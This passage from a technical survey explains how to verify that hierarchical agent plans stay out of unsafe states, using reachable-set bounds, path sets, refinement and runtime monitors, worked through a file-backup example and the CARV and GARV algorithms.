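4. Collect the primitive actions that are still reachable from h.

If a remaining action adds f, then f is a possible addition, and if one deletes f, then f is a possible deletion. The addition is guaranteed if at least one remaining action adds f, none deletes it, and h is unmarked. The rule for guaranteed deletions is the same, with adding and deleting swapped.

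Olz and colleagues illustrate this with a truck that can drive between locations A, B and C. The task get-to(C) has four refinements. In two of them, the truck drives straight to C from A or B. In the other two, it first carries out get-to(A) or get-to(B) and then drives to C. The tasks refer to one another, so the truck may make any number of detours. But all four refinements end with a drive to C, so the third step removes the detours, and the program derives being at C as a guaranteed effect.

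The action get-to(C) also does not guarantee that the truck is no longer at A or B, because the model allows a state in which the truck is at both. From such a state, driving from A to C leaves "at B" true. Olz and colleagues suggest restricting the starting states with *mutex* relations, which specify that certain facts cannot be true together. This tightens the bounds but adds an assumption that the designer has to justify.

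The procedure recovers the exact effects of Backup and Tidy. Both refinements of Backup add B and neither changes O, so Backup is guaranteed to add B. Tidy has one refinement that deletes O and one that is empty, so the deletion is possible but not guaranteed.

When the simplified procedure is inexact, its errors are on the cautious side. Ignoring preconditions adds refinements that could never run. With more refinements, fewer facts are true after every one and more facts are true after at least one. So if the original task can run at all, every guaranteed effect the procedure finds is a true postcondition of that task. The possible effects it finds include all the real ones. Putting these results into the four lists of the angelic notation gives a correct REACH+.

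Ignoring preconditions causes more false alarms. Suppose Tidy has a third refinement that deletes the original and then the copy, and deleting the copy requires O. This refinement can never run, because its first step makes O false. The procedure ignores the precondition, so it lists B as a fact that Tidy may delete. REACH+ for [Backup, Tidy] then contains { }, and the checker can no longer certify the plan, even though it is still safe.

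The inferred effects don't give a REACH−. An inferred possible effect may come only from refinements that cannot run. Even exact possible effects are not enough, because Olz and colleagues define them one fact at a time, and two effects that are each possible may never occur together. From {O}, Migrate can add B and can delete O, but it cannot delete O without adding B. An exact possible effect from a known starting state does prove a plan unsafe if the unsafe set depends only on that fact, for example if every state without O is unsafe.

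Preconditions are also easier to handle for REACH+ than for REACH−. The procedure can find facts that every refinement requires, such as O for Backup, by checking that each refinement contains an action that needs the fact, with no earlier action that adds it. If such a fact is false, the checker can set REACH+ to the empty set. For REACH−, the checker needs a condition that guarantees that some refinement can run, and deciding whether a set of facts guarantees this is the plan existence problem again.

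In *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) compared an approximation of this kind with exact preconditions and effects on International Planning Competition benchmarks. They note that inferred effects have already helped people write and understand planning models and have sped up hierarchical planners.

### Summary conditions

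In earlier work on coordinating several agents, Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007) summarised a task in a similar way, by conditions that must hold and conditions that may hold, depending on the refinement. According to Olz and colleagues, the 2007 algorithms run in polynomial time and can handle steps that overlap in time, which the fixed-order procedure cannot, but they do not allow recursion. They account for interactions between preconditions and effects within a task's immediate refinements, but lose this information further down the hierarchy.

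In an addendum to their paper on summary information, De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017) derive such summaries for hierarchies closer to those people write in practice. They also show how to give the summarised tasks to a classical planner, which treats them as single actions and returns an abstract plan. Olz and colleagues point out that the 2016 version of De Silva and colleagues' algorithm finds only some of the facts that must hold.

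A safety checker can use a summary that lists only some of the effects that must happen, as long as it lists every effect that may happen. If an effect is missing from the "must" list but still appears as a possible effect, REACH+ becomes larger, and the worst result is a false alarm. If the summary omits a possible effect altogether, REACH+ can exclude a real end state, and the checker may certify an unsafe plan.

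### Sound abstraction in the situation calculus

The methods so far assume a finite list of facts. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* uses a richer logic, where the initial situation may be only partly known and the world may contain infinitely many objects. The designer writes a high-level theory and a low-level theory, and connects them with a *refinement mapping*, which assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fact.

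In the paper's example, an agent ships a parcel from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action "deliver" stands for unloading the parcel and getting a signature, and the high-level fact "delivered" means both have happened. "Priority" means the weather is bad or the parcel is an express shipment. In the low-level theory, this parcel is express, but the high-level theory leaves open whether it is a priority shipment. Priority shipments may not take route B, so the high-level theory allows a trip by route B that the low-level theory rules out, and in this respect it behaves like an over-approximation.

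A high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if its models match those of the low-level theory step by step. This match lets a planner refine high-level actions one at a time without backtracking. It also ensures that if the low-level theory allows a refinement of a high-level action to occur, the high-level theory allows that action. A checker can therefore rule out behaviour by showing that the high-level theory forbids it. A *complete abstraction* gives guarantees in the other direction. If the low-level theory implies that some refinement achieves a result, the high-level theory must imply this too. Every action that the high-level theory allows must also have a refinement that the low-level theory allows.

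The step-by-step match is a strong requirement, and Tidy fails it whether or not the high-level theory includes O. Without O, the theory cannot determine whether Backup can run after Tidy, because Backup can run if the agent kept the original but not if it deleted it. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for sound and complete abstraction, which a designer can use to verify a proposed mapping.

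*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* also records who makes each choice. It splits every action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. For example, the agent chooses to drive, and the environment determines whether a tyre goes flat. The designer maps the agent's part and the complete action to separate low-level programs, which keeps the two kinds of choice separate.

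### Images of learned skills

For many robot skills there is no list of refinements to analyse. Opening a cupboard may be the work of a control program that reads sensors and drives motors until some stopping condition holds. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, describe such a skill o by its *initiation set*, the states in which the robot can start it, and its *image*. The image of o from a set of states X is

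Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X},

where P(s′ | s, o) is the probability of ending in s′ after starting in s. This is the reachable set of the skill from X, with chance outcomes included.

Konidaris and colleagues prove that initiation sets and images are enough to decide whether a robot is certain to be able to execute a plan. The robot computes the image after each skill and checks that it lies inside the initiation set of the next one. They treat the goal as a final skill that can start only in goal states. A safety checker can similarly add a dummy skill to the end of the plan that can start in any state outside the unsafe set. If the extended plan passes the test, the robot can execute the original plan and cannot end in an unsafe state.

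An image can be arbitrarily complicated, so Konidaris and colleagues look for skills with simpler ones. The *effect set* of a skill contains every state the skill can end in from any permitted start state. It always contains the image, so it is a correct REACH+. For Backup, which can start only when O is true, the effect set is {{O, B}}, which loses no information. For Tidy, it contains all four states, because Tidy can end in { } if it starts in { }. A checker using this set would reject [Backup, Tidy].

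The missing information is that Tidy never touches B. Konidaris and colleagues record this in a *mask*, a list of the variables that a skill can change. They then compute the image as

Image(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Remainder(X, o),

where Remainder(X, o) contains the states that agree with some state in X on every variable outside the mask. After Backup, X is {{O, B}}. Tidy's mask contains only O, so the remainder is {{B}, {O, B}}. Intersecting it with the effect set leaves these two states, and the plan is safe again. The mask is a frame assumption in another form, and the proof fails if the skill changes a variable outside it.

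The formula is exact only for some skills. In a simulated playroom with 33 sensor features, a hand that moves to a button stops within 0.05 units of it, and its exact position depends on where it started. The effect set includes every such position, so it is larger than the image from any one start. The extra positions don't affect which skills the robot can use next. Konidaris and colleagues call a model *sound* if it predicts exactly the states that the robot could be in, and *suitable* if it only has to determine correctly whether the next skill can run. A suitable model may still raise a false alarm about an unsafe state near the button, unless the designer includes the dummy safety skill among the skills that the model must handle correctly. Other skills, such as "walk through the door you are facing", lead to different rooms from different starts, so Konidaris and colleagues suggest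 treating each door as a separate skill.

These results apply to the true initiation sets, effect sets and masks, which a robot that learns its own model does not have. It can tell whether a skill can start in its current state, but it has to run the skill to find out what happens. In one experiment, a robot used camera data, map locations and joint angles to learn a model of a task that involved taking a bottle from a cupboard, and then planned with that model. The method of combining the sets is proven correct, but the learned sets are statistical estimates.

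### Why samples cannot prove a universal bound

An over-approximation must include every outcome with a probability above zero. Without further assumptions, no finite number of trials can establish that it does. Suppose Backup fails to make a copy in 3 runs out of 1,000 on average. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − 0.003)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 1,000. A tester who saw no failures could easily conclude that Backup always adds B. An agent that relied on 100 such backups would have about a 26% chance of at least one failure.

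Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use. If every test copied to the disk, the results provide no information about copying to the cloud. A statistical bound applies to the distribution of starting states and refinements that the tester sampled from, while REACH+ must hold for every starting state and refinement. An outcome that was rare in testing may become common if the agent, or an adversary choosing for it, chooses refinements differently. A learning program can enlarge its estimate to include states similar to those it observed, but this does not prove that the estimate includes every reachable state.

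Samples are much better evidence for REACH−. If a tester correctly records that a trial of Tidy started in {O} and ended in { }, then { } is reachable from {O}. One such trial is enough to show that Tidy is unsafe from {O}, as long as the tool has not changed since.

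## Checking a sequence of actions and refining the undecided parts

Once each high-level action has sound bounds, a checker can combine them into bounds for a whole plan. If these leave the plan's safety undecided, the checker has to refine some of the actions, and the amount of computation needed depends largely on which ones it refines.

### The composition rule

The checker starts with the set that contains only the initial state s. For each action in turn, it applies the action's bound to every state in the current set and takes the union of the results. For a plan [h₁, …, hₙ], the over-approximation is

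S₀⁺ = {s},  Sᵢ⁺ = the union of REACH+(s′, hᵢ) over all s′ in Sᵢ₋₁⁺,

and the last set, Sₙ⁺, is REACH+ for the whole plan. The under-approximation follows the same rule with REACH− and gives sets Sᵢ⁻.

We can prove by induction that both bounds stay correct at every step. Let Sᵢ be the exact set of states reachable after i actions. For i = 0, the exact set and both bounds equal {s}. Suppose that Sᵢ₋₁⁻ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁⁺.

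- If t is in Sᵢ, the agent can get to t by carrying out hᵢ from some s′ in Sᵢ₋₁. Then s′ is in Sᵢ₋₁⁺ and t is in REACH+(s′, hᵢ), so t is in Sᵢ⁺.
- If t is in Sᵢ⁻, it is in REACH−(s′, hᵢ) for some s′ in Sᵢ₋₁⁻. The agent can really reach s′, and can really reach t from there, so t is in Sᵢ.

The proof must use the same kind of bound for every action. Applying REACH− for one action and REACH+ for the next gives a set that may both omit reachable states and include unreachable ones, so it proves nothing.

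Program analysts chain descriptions of function calls in a similar way. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of description. A "may summary" φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ means that a call from a state satisfying φ₁ can reach only states that satisfy φ₂. A "must summary" φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ means that every state satisfying φ₂ is reachable from every state satisfying φ₁. If the next call has a summary φ₃ ⇒ φ₄, two may summaries combine only if every state satisfying φ₂ also satisfies φ₃. Two must summaries combine if at least one state satisfies both φ₂ and φ₃, because the first call can reach that state and the second can reach every state satisfying φ₄ from it. A checker can therefore prove a violation by finding one chain of states, but a proof of safety has to account for every possible chain.

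With N states and n actions, the rule takes at most n × N look-ups, plus the work of forming the unions. This is manageable for the four states of the backup example but not for the trillion states that forty facts produce. The checker can instead record whether each fact is true, false or unknown, so that forty entries can describe a set of up to 2⁴⁰ states. Hahsler, in *Automated Planning*, notes that keeping sets in this form reduces the complexity from exponential in the number of facts to linear.

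The saving lasts only while the set has a short description after every action. The set {{O}, {B}} has no short description in this form, because the three-valued record cannot express how one fact depends on another. The checker must therefore replace the set with a larger one when it computes REACH+, or with a smaller one, such as {{B}}, when it computes REACH−. Both replacements are sound, but they lose information.

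### How the checker loses precision

Recording O and B separately causes the false alarm about Migrate, which from {O} can end only in {O} or {B}. Adding the constraint "O or B" to the description removes the alarm. The set after Migrate is now {{O}, {B}, {O, B}}. The last state is unreachable but safe, so the plan passes. The constraint also scales better than writing two alternative descriptions of Migrate and taking their union. If the agent migrates ten files separately, it needs only ten constraints, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternative descriptions.

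Whether an extra state is harmless depends on the actions that follow. Suppose the next action is Dedupe, which starts two clean-up jobs at the same time. One deletes the original if it finds a copy, and the other deletes the copy if it finds an original. If both versions exist, each job may find the other version before either has deleted anything, and the user loses the file. If only one version exists, Dedupe changes nothing. The plan [Migrate, Dedupe] is safe from {O}, because Migrate leaves exactly one version. But the checker's set after Migrate includes {O, B}, from which Dedupe can end in { }, so the checker raises a false alarm again.

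The checker could avoid it by tracking the stronger constraint "exactly one of O and B". It could also compute the combined effect of the two actions and simplify only at the end. The joint result is {{O}, {B}}, and simplifying this to "O or B" does no harm if no action follows.

*Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes the general condition in terms of abstract interpretation, the theory of running programs on simplified descriptions of sets of states. A function is "locally complete" for the output of the previous function if simplifying that output first leads to an equally precise result. If this holds for each pair of consecutive functions, no loss of precision spreads along the run. Dedupe is locally complete for the output of Migrate if the checker tracks "exactly one", but not if it tracks only "O or B". Local completeness can also depend on how a designer divides the work into actions.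 A designer who defines [Migrate, Dedupe] as one action with its own description may get the verdict "safe", while the two-action version gets "unknown", even though the possible runs are the same.

A weaker condition, which *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) calls ε-partial completeness, limits the loss of precision to ε under a chosen measure of distance. This is useful if the unsafe states are more than ε away from the reachable ones, as they may be for a robot that stays well clear of a wall. It is less useful in the file example, where the single extra state { } is enough to cause a false alarm.

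Small losses of precision can also compound. Suppose an object on a turntable may be anywhere in a square one metre wide, centred on the axis, and each action turns the table by 45°. A checker that stores only a range for each of two coordinates must enclose the turned square in an upright one, which is √2 times as wide. After eight turns the object is back where it started, but the checker's square is (√2)⁸ = 16 metres wide. If the checker worked out all eight turns together before enclosing the result, the square would still be one metre wide. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) discusses this *wrapping effect*, in which errors grow because each over-approximation starts from the previous one.

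### ANGELIC-SEARCH

ANGELIC-SEARCH is a planning algorithm that already handles undecided plans. It uses the two results about goals to decide which plans to drop, commit to or refine. It usually starts from a single top-level action called Act. In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell give the example of tidying a room, where Act can be replaced by "move one misplaced object to its place, then Act again", or by the empty sequence if nothing is out of place.

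The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Create a first-in, first-out queue that contains only the initial plan.
2. If the queue is empty, report failure.
3. Remove the plan at the front of the queue. New plans join at the back, so this is always one of the plans that took the fewest replacements to produce.
4. Compute REACH+ for this plan. If it misses the goal, drop the plan and return to step 2.
5. If the plan contains only primitive actions, return it as the solution. REACH+ is exact for such a plan, so the plan achieves the goal.
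6. Find the goal states that are in the plan's REACH−.
7. If there are any, and the plan passes a test called MAKING-PROGRESS, choose one of them as the final state. Call the procedure DECOMPOSE to work out the primitive steps, and return the result.
8. Otherwise, choose a high-level action in the plan. Call the steps before it the prefix and the steps after it the suffix.
9. For each refinement of that action, add the plan "prefix, refinement, suffix" to the queue. Return to step 2.

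DECOMPOSE works backwards from the chosen final state. It removes the last action and looks for a state in REACH− for the remaining plan from which, according to REACH−, the removed action can reach the final state. It then calls ANGELIC-SEARCH to find primitive steps that implement the removed action between these two states. The earlier state becomes the target for the preceding action, and DECOMPOSE repeats the process until no actions are left.

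The MAKING-PROGRESS test prevents an endless loop. Without it, if REACH− for Act contains a goal state, the algorithm could commit to [Act] immediately. DECOMPOSE would then call ANGELIC-SEARCH on the same problem with the same plan, and ANGELIC-SEARCH would commit to [Act] again.

Suppose the user wants to delete the original and keep a copy, so the only goal state is {B}. The only refinement of Act is [Backup, Tidy]. With exact descriptions, REACH− for [Backup, Tidy] from {O} contains {B}, so the algorithm commits to this plan. DECOMPOSE removes Tidy and finds the intermediate state {O, B}. A search for Tidy from {O, B} to {B} returns the deletion, and a search for Backup from {O} to {O, B} returns one of the two ways of copying. The algorithm never has to try combinations of a refinement of Backup with a refinement of Tidy.

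### The safety version

If we give ANGELIC-SEARCH the unsafe set in place of the goal, it becomes a safety checker. Any solution it returns is a way to lose the file, and "failure" means that no refinement ends in an unsafe state. This holds because the algorithm drops a plan only if the plan's REACH+ doesn't overlap the unsafe set, and otherwise replaces it with all its refinements. So when the queue is empty, every complete refinement of the original plan is also a refinement of some plan the algorithm dropped.

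A checker that needs only a verdict can leave out DECOMPOSE:

1. Create a queue that contains only the plan to check.
2. If the queue is empty, answer "safe".
3. Remove a plan p from the queue. If REACH+(s, p) misses the unsafe set, return to step 2.
4. If REACH−(s, p) meets the unsafe set, answer "unsafe".
5. If the time limit has passed, answer "unknown".
6. Choose a high-level action in p. For each of its refinements, add to the queue a copy of p with the refinement in place of the action. Return to step 2.

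A plan of primitive actions never reaches step 6, because its bounds are exact and step 3 or step 4 determines whether the plan is safe. DECOMPOSE can still be useful after an "unsafe" verdict, to show the designer a specific run that ends in an unsafe state. To check the states during a run as well as the end states, the checker needs path sets instead of reachable sets.

In step 6, a safety checker may skip a refinement only if the refinement cannot run from any state in REACH+ of the prefix. This rule is stricter than in planning, where a planner may skip refinements that it predicts cannot run and at worst misses a solution.

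With the weak description of Backup, in which the action may add B but is not guaranteed to, the checker leaves [Backup, Tidy] undecided on the first pass. It then replaces Backup with its two refinements, copying to the disk and copying to the cloud. Each resulting plan has {O, B} as its only possible state after the first step, and Tidy cannot remove B, so both plans pass. The checker has evaluated three plans without refining Tidy.

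Refining Tidy first takes longer. It produces two plans, Backup followed by the deletion and Backup alone. Backup alone passes, but the other plan is still undecided because, with this description of Backup, the deletion may remove the only version of the file. The checker still has to refine Backup, so it evaluates five plans instead of three.

Adding a separate plan for each refinement can also bring back the exponential growth that the bounds were meant to avoid. The plan of six actions with ten refinements each would again become a million plans. The checker can instead keep a single plan and replace the action's REACH+ with the union of REACH+ over its refinements, which requires checking only sixty refinements for the six actions. With explicit sets of states, this loses no precision, because the next action's results depend only on its starting state. With compact descriptions, however,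 the union may need simplifying, which can cause a new false alarm. Separate plans are therefore worth the extra computation mainly where the union is too imprecise.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

To choose which action to refine, the checker can trace how the unsafe state got into REACH+. It starts from an unsafe state in the final set and works backwards, at each step picking a state from the previous set that could have led to the current one. In the example with the weak Backup, this gives {O} at the start, {O} after Backup, and { } after Tidy.

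The checker then compares each step with REACH−. This confirms that Tidy can end in { } from {O}. But {O} is not in REACH−({O}, Backup), so the checker has no proof that Backup can leave the agent without a copy, and it refines Backup. If every step had been confirmed, the sequence would be a real violation and the checker would return "unsafe". If several steps are unconfirmed, it often makes sense to refine the earliest, because a smaller set at that point can make all later sets smaller too.

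This is a form of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, a standard method for verifying programs. *Compositional Safety Verification with Max-SMT* (2015) describes the method as over-approximating the reachable states and, whenever a state in the approximation violates the safety condition, either reporting a true counterexample or refining the approximation. In planning, refining an action means replacing it with more basic ones, but in program verification, refining an approximation means making it more precise, for example by tracking a new constraint.

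A safety checker for plans can remove the false alarm about Migrate either by replacing the action with its two refinements or by adding the constraint "O or B". For [Migrate, Dedupe], Craig interpolation can find the right constraint, which is a condition that is always true after the first part of the suspect sequence and makes the rest of the sequence impossible. "Exactly one of O and B" is such a condition, because it always holds after Migrate, and Dedupe cannot lose the file when it holds. *Elusive but Coverable* mentions the framework Abstract Interpretation Refinement, which extends this kind of repair to arbitrary ways of describing sets.

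More precise descriptions do not always improve REACH−. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* points out that adding predicates to a model can remove some of its "must" transitions. A must transition from one group of states to another requires every state in the first group to have a step into the second. If a new predicate splits the second group in two, some states in the first may lead only to one half and others only to the other, so there is no must transition to either half. The checker can keep its earlier results and combine them with the new ones, since the union of two correct under-approximations is also correct, as is the intersection of two correct over-approximations.

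*Underapproximation of Procedure Summaries for Integer Programs* (2012) describes two program verification algorithms that combine both kinds of bound. Smash combines may and must summaries to check programs piece by piece, but does not handle recursion. Whale explores some execution paths and uses over-approximations to turn the results into summaries that suffice to prove a given safety property.

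### When the loop stops

Without recursion, a plan has finitely many complete refinements, so the safety version always finishes if it has enough time. Recursion can make it run forever. Suppose an action called Sweep has two refinements, the empty sequence and "inspect one file, then Sweep again", and inspecting a file changes nothing. Each time the checker replaces Sweep, one of the resulting plans ends in Sweep again. If the only description of Sweep is that it can end in any state, the checker can't clear that plan without replacing Sweep once more, so it never finishes.

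A better description helps more here than further replacements. The description "Sweep changes nothing" passes the local test on bounds, and the checker can use it to certify a plan containing Sweep without replacing that action.

For a fixed-order hierarchy with a finite set of states, a checker can also guarantee that it terminates by storing the answer for each action and pair of states in a table, so that it never repeats a query. *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (2014) uses a similar approach for programs whose procedures call themselves. Its algorithm keeps over- and under-approximations of what each procedure does, and for programs with only true-or-false variables it makes each query at most once.

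If the number of states is infinite, the checker may need *widening*, which replaces two over-approximations with a more general one that covers both. For example, after finding that a repeated action may leave one, two, or three copies, the checker can generalize to "any number of copies" instead of counting forever. The loop then terminates, but the extra generality may cause a false alarm.

The order in which the checker takes plans from the queue also matters if there is recursion. With a first-in, first-out queue, the checker will eventually find any unsafe refinement. If it always takes the newest plan, it may keep expanding one recursive action and never find a violation elsewhere in the queue. The order makes less difference for a safe plan without recursion, because the checker has to empty the queue before it can answer "safe".

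### CARV

Rober and How's algorithm, Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification (CARV), refines its bounds on reachable states only where they overlap the unsafe region. It checks systems in which a neural network controls a machine such as a robot. These systems run in short time steps, which we can think of as a long sequence of primitive actions, and CARV must show that the machine stays out of the unsafe region at every step.

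CARV can compute an over-approximation in two ways. The "concrete" method computes each set from the one before it, which is fast but subject to the wrapping effect. The "symbolic" method computes the effect of several time steps together, which is more precise but slows down as the number of steps grows. CARV uses the concrete method until a set overlaps the unsafe region. It then looks back up to k_max steps for sets it has already computed symbolically, and tries to recompute the conflicting set directly from one of them. If this fails, it rebuilds a chain of symbolic sets from the start in jumps of k_max steps. If the conflict remains, CARV returns "false", which corresponds to the verdict "unknown" because CARV has no under-approximation.

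Rober and How compared CARV with three other methods on two problems. The first was a double integrator, a simple system with a position and a velocity, run for 30 time steps. In the second, a ground robot had to avoid two circular obstacles over 52 time steps.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting set into small pieces | 20.79 s | 540.10 s |
| Symbolic method throughout | 29.42 s | out of memory |
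| Symbolic method on a fixed schedule | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

For the ground robot, splitting the starting set produced 648 pieces and required 33,696 set computations, which used all 32 GB of the computer's memory. The fully symbolic method ran out of memory after computing 40 sets. The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV, but two of its sets near the end overlapped an obstacle. CARV used only concrete sets for the first 35 steps and started refining when it found a conflict with the second obstacle.

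CARV was also less sensitive to the choice of k_max. Rober and How tried values from 6 to 24. CARV verified the ground robot for every value from 8 upwards, while the fixed schedule succeeded only at 8. They then enlarged the radius of both obstacles. The fixed schedule failed after an increase of 0.002, and splitting the starting set worked up to 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with k_max = 10 and up to 0.29 with k_max = 24. No method that uses box-shaped sets could work beyond 0.33.

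Both problems and their neural networks are small, and Rober and How used simple versions of the competing methods, with a uniform schedule and a way of splitting that they found by trial and error. They have not proved that a larger k_max always works if a smaller one does. CARV also has no hierarchy to refine, so we can't predict from its timings how fast a checker for hierarchical plans would be. But the same strategy would work for [Migrate, Dedupe]. The checker would describe the two actions separately at first, and work out their joint effect only if it raised an alarm using the separate descriptions.

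### How much effort bounds save in planning

Older tests of hierarchical planners show how much bounds can reduce the search for a plan. Wolfe and colleagues compared three planners with DASH-A*, which uses bounds on reachable sets and costs and also splits the problem into subproblems. Angelic Hierarchical A* (AHA*) uses such bounds without splitting the problem, SAHTN splits the problem and reuses solutions but has no such bounds, and LAMA has no hierarchy. The table gives median times over five random instances in which a robot had to move three objects, in a discrete grid world and in a continuous version of the task.

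| Planner | Angelic bounds | Subproblems | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | no | no | 382.02 s | not reported |
| SAHTN | no | yes | 656.80 s | 17.76 s |
| AHA* | yes | no | 51.04 s | 235.28 s |
| DASH-A* | yes | yes | 8.02 s | 28.73 s |

In the discrete task, DASH-A* was about 80 times as fast as SAHTN, which also splits the problem into parts. Bounds probably account for much of the difference, though Wolfe and colleagues also attribute it to the large number of reachable states SAHTN had to handle for each high-level action. DASH-A* was about six times as fast as AHA* with three objects and twelve times as fast with four.

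The benefit depends on how tight the bounds are. In the continuous task, Wolfe and colleagues had only weak bounds, and SAHTN was faster than DASH-A*. AHA*, which relies on the bounds most heavily, was by far the slowest. In a third domain, where a robot had to cross a large grid, AHA* was slightly faster than DASH-A* because splitting the problem helped little.

None of these tests measures safety checking. The planners were searching for a single lowest-cost plan, so they could ignore any plan whose lower bound on cost was too high. A safety checker cannot ignore high-cost plans, because an agent may also lose the file by following one of them.

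## Checking the states passed through during an action

The tests so far mostly concern where a plan can end. A plan can pass them and still lose the file.

[Tidy, Backup] is the backup plan in the wrong order. From {O}, Tidy either keeps the original or deletes it. If the agent keeps it, Backup makes a copy and the plan ends in {O, B}. If the agent deletes it, the state is { } and Backup cannot run without an original. A run that gets stuck like this has no end state, so it adds nothing to the reachable set:

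REACH({O}, [Tidy, Backup]) = {{O, B}}.

Even a checker with exact reachable sets would find only that the action ends in a safe state, although the agent may have deleted the only version of the file before then.

The composition rule does reveal this problem, because the set after Tidy is {{ }, {O}}. Comparing the set after each action with the unsafe set is enough when every refinement is at most one step long. It isn't enough for Replace, a high-level action that updates a file by deleting the original and then writing a new version. From {O}, Replace passes through { } and ends in {O}. Its reachable set is {{O}}, so it appears to change nothing if we check only end states. But if the computer crashes between the two steps, the user has no file.

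### Path sets

One remedy is to bound the states in the middle of an action as well as those at the end. The *path set* PATH(s, h) contains every state the agent can pass through while carrying out h from s, including in runs that stop early. It always contains s itself. For the two examples,

PATH({O}, [Tidy, Backup]) = {{O}, { }, {O, B}}

PATH({O}, Replace) = {{O}, { }}.

Both sets contain { }, so the checker certifies neither plan. Replace is harmless if a copy already exists, since PATH({O, B}, Replace) is {{O, B}, {B}}. The plan [Backup, Replace] is therefore safe throughout.

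As with reachable sets, the checker usually works with an over-approximation, PATH+. To compute it for a whole plan, the checker needs two bounds for each action. REACH+ gives the states in which the next action can start, and PATH+ gives the states the agent can pass through from there:

PATH+(s, [h₁, …, hₙ]) = the union of PATH+(s′, hᵢ) over all i and all s′ in Sᵢ₋₁⁺,

where Sᵢ₋₁⁺ is the set that the composition rule gives after i − 1 actions. This is sound because the agent starts hᵢ only after completing the earlier actions, so it must start in one of those states. If the result misses the unsafe set, the agent never enters an unsafe state, whether or not the run finishes.

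A designer can test a hand-written PATH+ one level down the hierarchy, as with REACH+. The set PATH+(s, h) must contain s and all of PATH+(s, r) for every refinement r of h. The test also works for recursive actions, even those that run forever, because the agent reaches each state on its path after finitely many steps and the earlier induction still applies. For example, the action that deletes the only copy and then calls itself forever has an empty reachable set, but its path set from {O} contains { }.

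Some shortcuts that are sound for end states are unsound for path sets. Suppose an action deletes the original and then restores it from the copy. Every refinement of this action requires B, so none can finish from {O}, and the checker may set REACH+ to the empty set. But the agent can still take the first step and lose the file. When computing PATH+, a checker may therefore skip a refinement only if the agent cannot take its first step.

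Proving a plan unsafe is easier because it requires only part of a run. The deletion in Tidy puts { } in an under-approximation of the path set for [Tidy, Backup], whatever happens afterwards.

### A permanent violation fact

A designer who already has a checker for end states may prefer instead to add a fact V to the model, meaning "a violation has occurred". Every primitive action that leads to an unsafe state also adds V, and no action deletes it. In the backup example, deleting the original adds V whenever B is false. The new unsafe set contains all states in which V is true. Replace now ends in {O, V}, so the usual test on REACH+ detects the violation.

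The designer must also revise the descriptions of the high-level actions. "Replace changes nothing" was exact when the model contained only O and B. Once the model includes V, the same description implies, under the frame assumption, that Replace never adds V, and a checker that relied on it would certify the action. The local test on bounds exposes the mistake, because the deletion inside Replace can add V, which the description doesn't allow.

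[Tidy, Backup] still passes the end-state test. After the deletion the state is {V} and Backup cannot run, so the run has no end state in which the checker could find V. A permanent fact therefore lets the checker detect violations only in runs that finish, unless it also counts partial runs.

Checking for V after each action would catch [Tidy, Backup], but not a run that stops in the middle of an action. A more thorough method turns every partial run into a complete one. The designer adds another fact, H, for "halted". A primitive action whose precondition is false then adds H instead of blocking the run, and once H is true, all later actions leave the state unchanged. [Tidy, Backup] can then end in {V, H}. To cover endless recursion, the designer also gives each high-level action an extra refinement that only adds H, so any run can stop there. If the starting state is safe and the sets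 are exact, this method gives the same verdicts as a path set.

### Monitors

Some safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, a rule might require the agent to get the user's approval before it deletes anything. Approval changes neither O nor B, so a run in which the agent gets approval and then deletes the original passes through the same states as a run in which it deletes the original first and gets approval afterward. A path set over O and B therefore cannot distinguish the two runs.

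A *monitor* can check the approval rule, which forbids a deletion before an approval. It is a small automaton with a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a function δ that gives the next state after each event, and a set Bad of states that mean the run has broken the rule. For the approval rule, the states could be "waiting", "approved" and "violated". From "waiting", an approval moves the monitor to "approved", and a deletion moves it to "violated", where it stays. The fact V amounts to a monitor with two states.

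The checker then searches the *product* of the model and the monitor, in which each state pairs a model state with a monitor state. If it compares every new pair with Bad, it finds a violation as soon as one occurs, even if the run hasn't finished.

| Method | Replace | [Tidy, Backup] | Order of events | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path sets | caught | caught | only if facts record it | a second bound for every action |
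| V, finished runs only | caught | missed | only if facts record it | V in every description |
| V, with partial runs | caught | caught | only if facts record it | V and H in every description |
| Monitor, checked at every step | caught | caught | covered | the events that each action can produce |

### GARV

Robot commands can hide intermediate states, as Replace does. A robot told to "go to the hall" may cross a construction area on the way, but a monitor that reads only the command will not detect this. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expands each command into the movements it may cause before the monitor reads it.

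GARV (Graph-Aware Refinement and Verification) takes as input a plan, a monitor, a map and an *action contract* for each action. The map is a graph of regions linked by permitted movements. Contracts normally cover only what an action requires beforehand and guarantees afterwards, but GARV's also list the movements and events that may occur during the action. For "go to L", the contract contains a single route if the navigation software always returns the same one, and otherwise every route it may return. For "inspect the sensor", the contract includes the robot's trip to the sensor only if that trip is documented.

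The algorithm searches over triples (v, q, i), where v is the robot's location, q is the monitor's state, and i is the number of the action in progress. From each triple, it follows every movement the contract allows and updates the monitor. If the monitor enters Bad, the algorithm records the route so far as a violation and does not extend it. When the robot completes an action, i increases by one.

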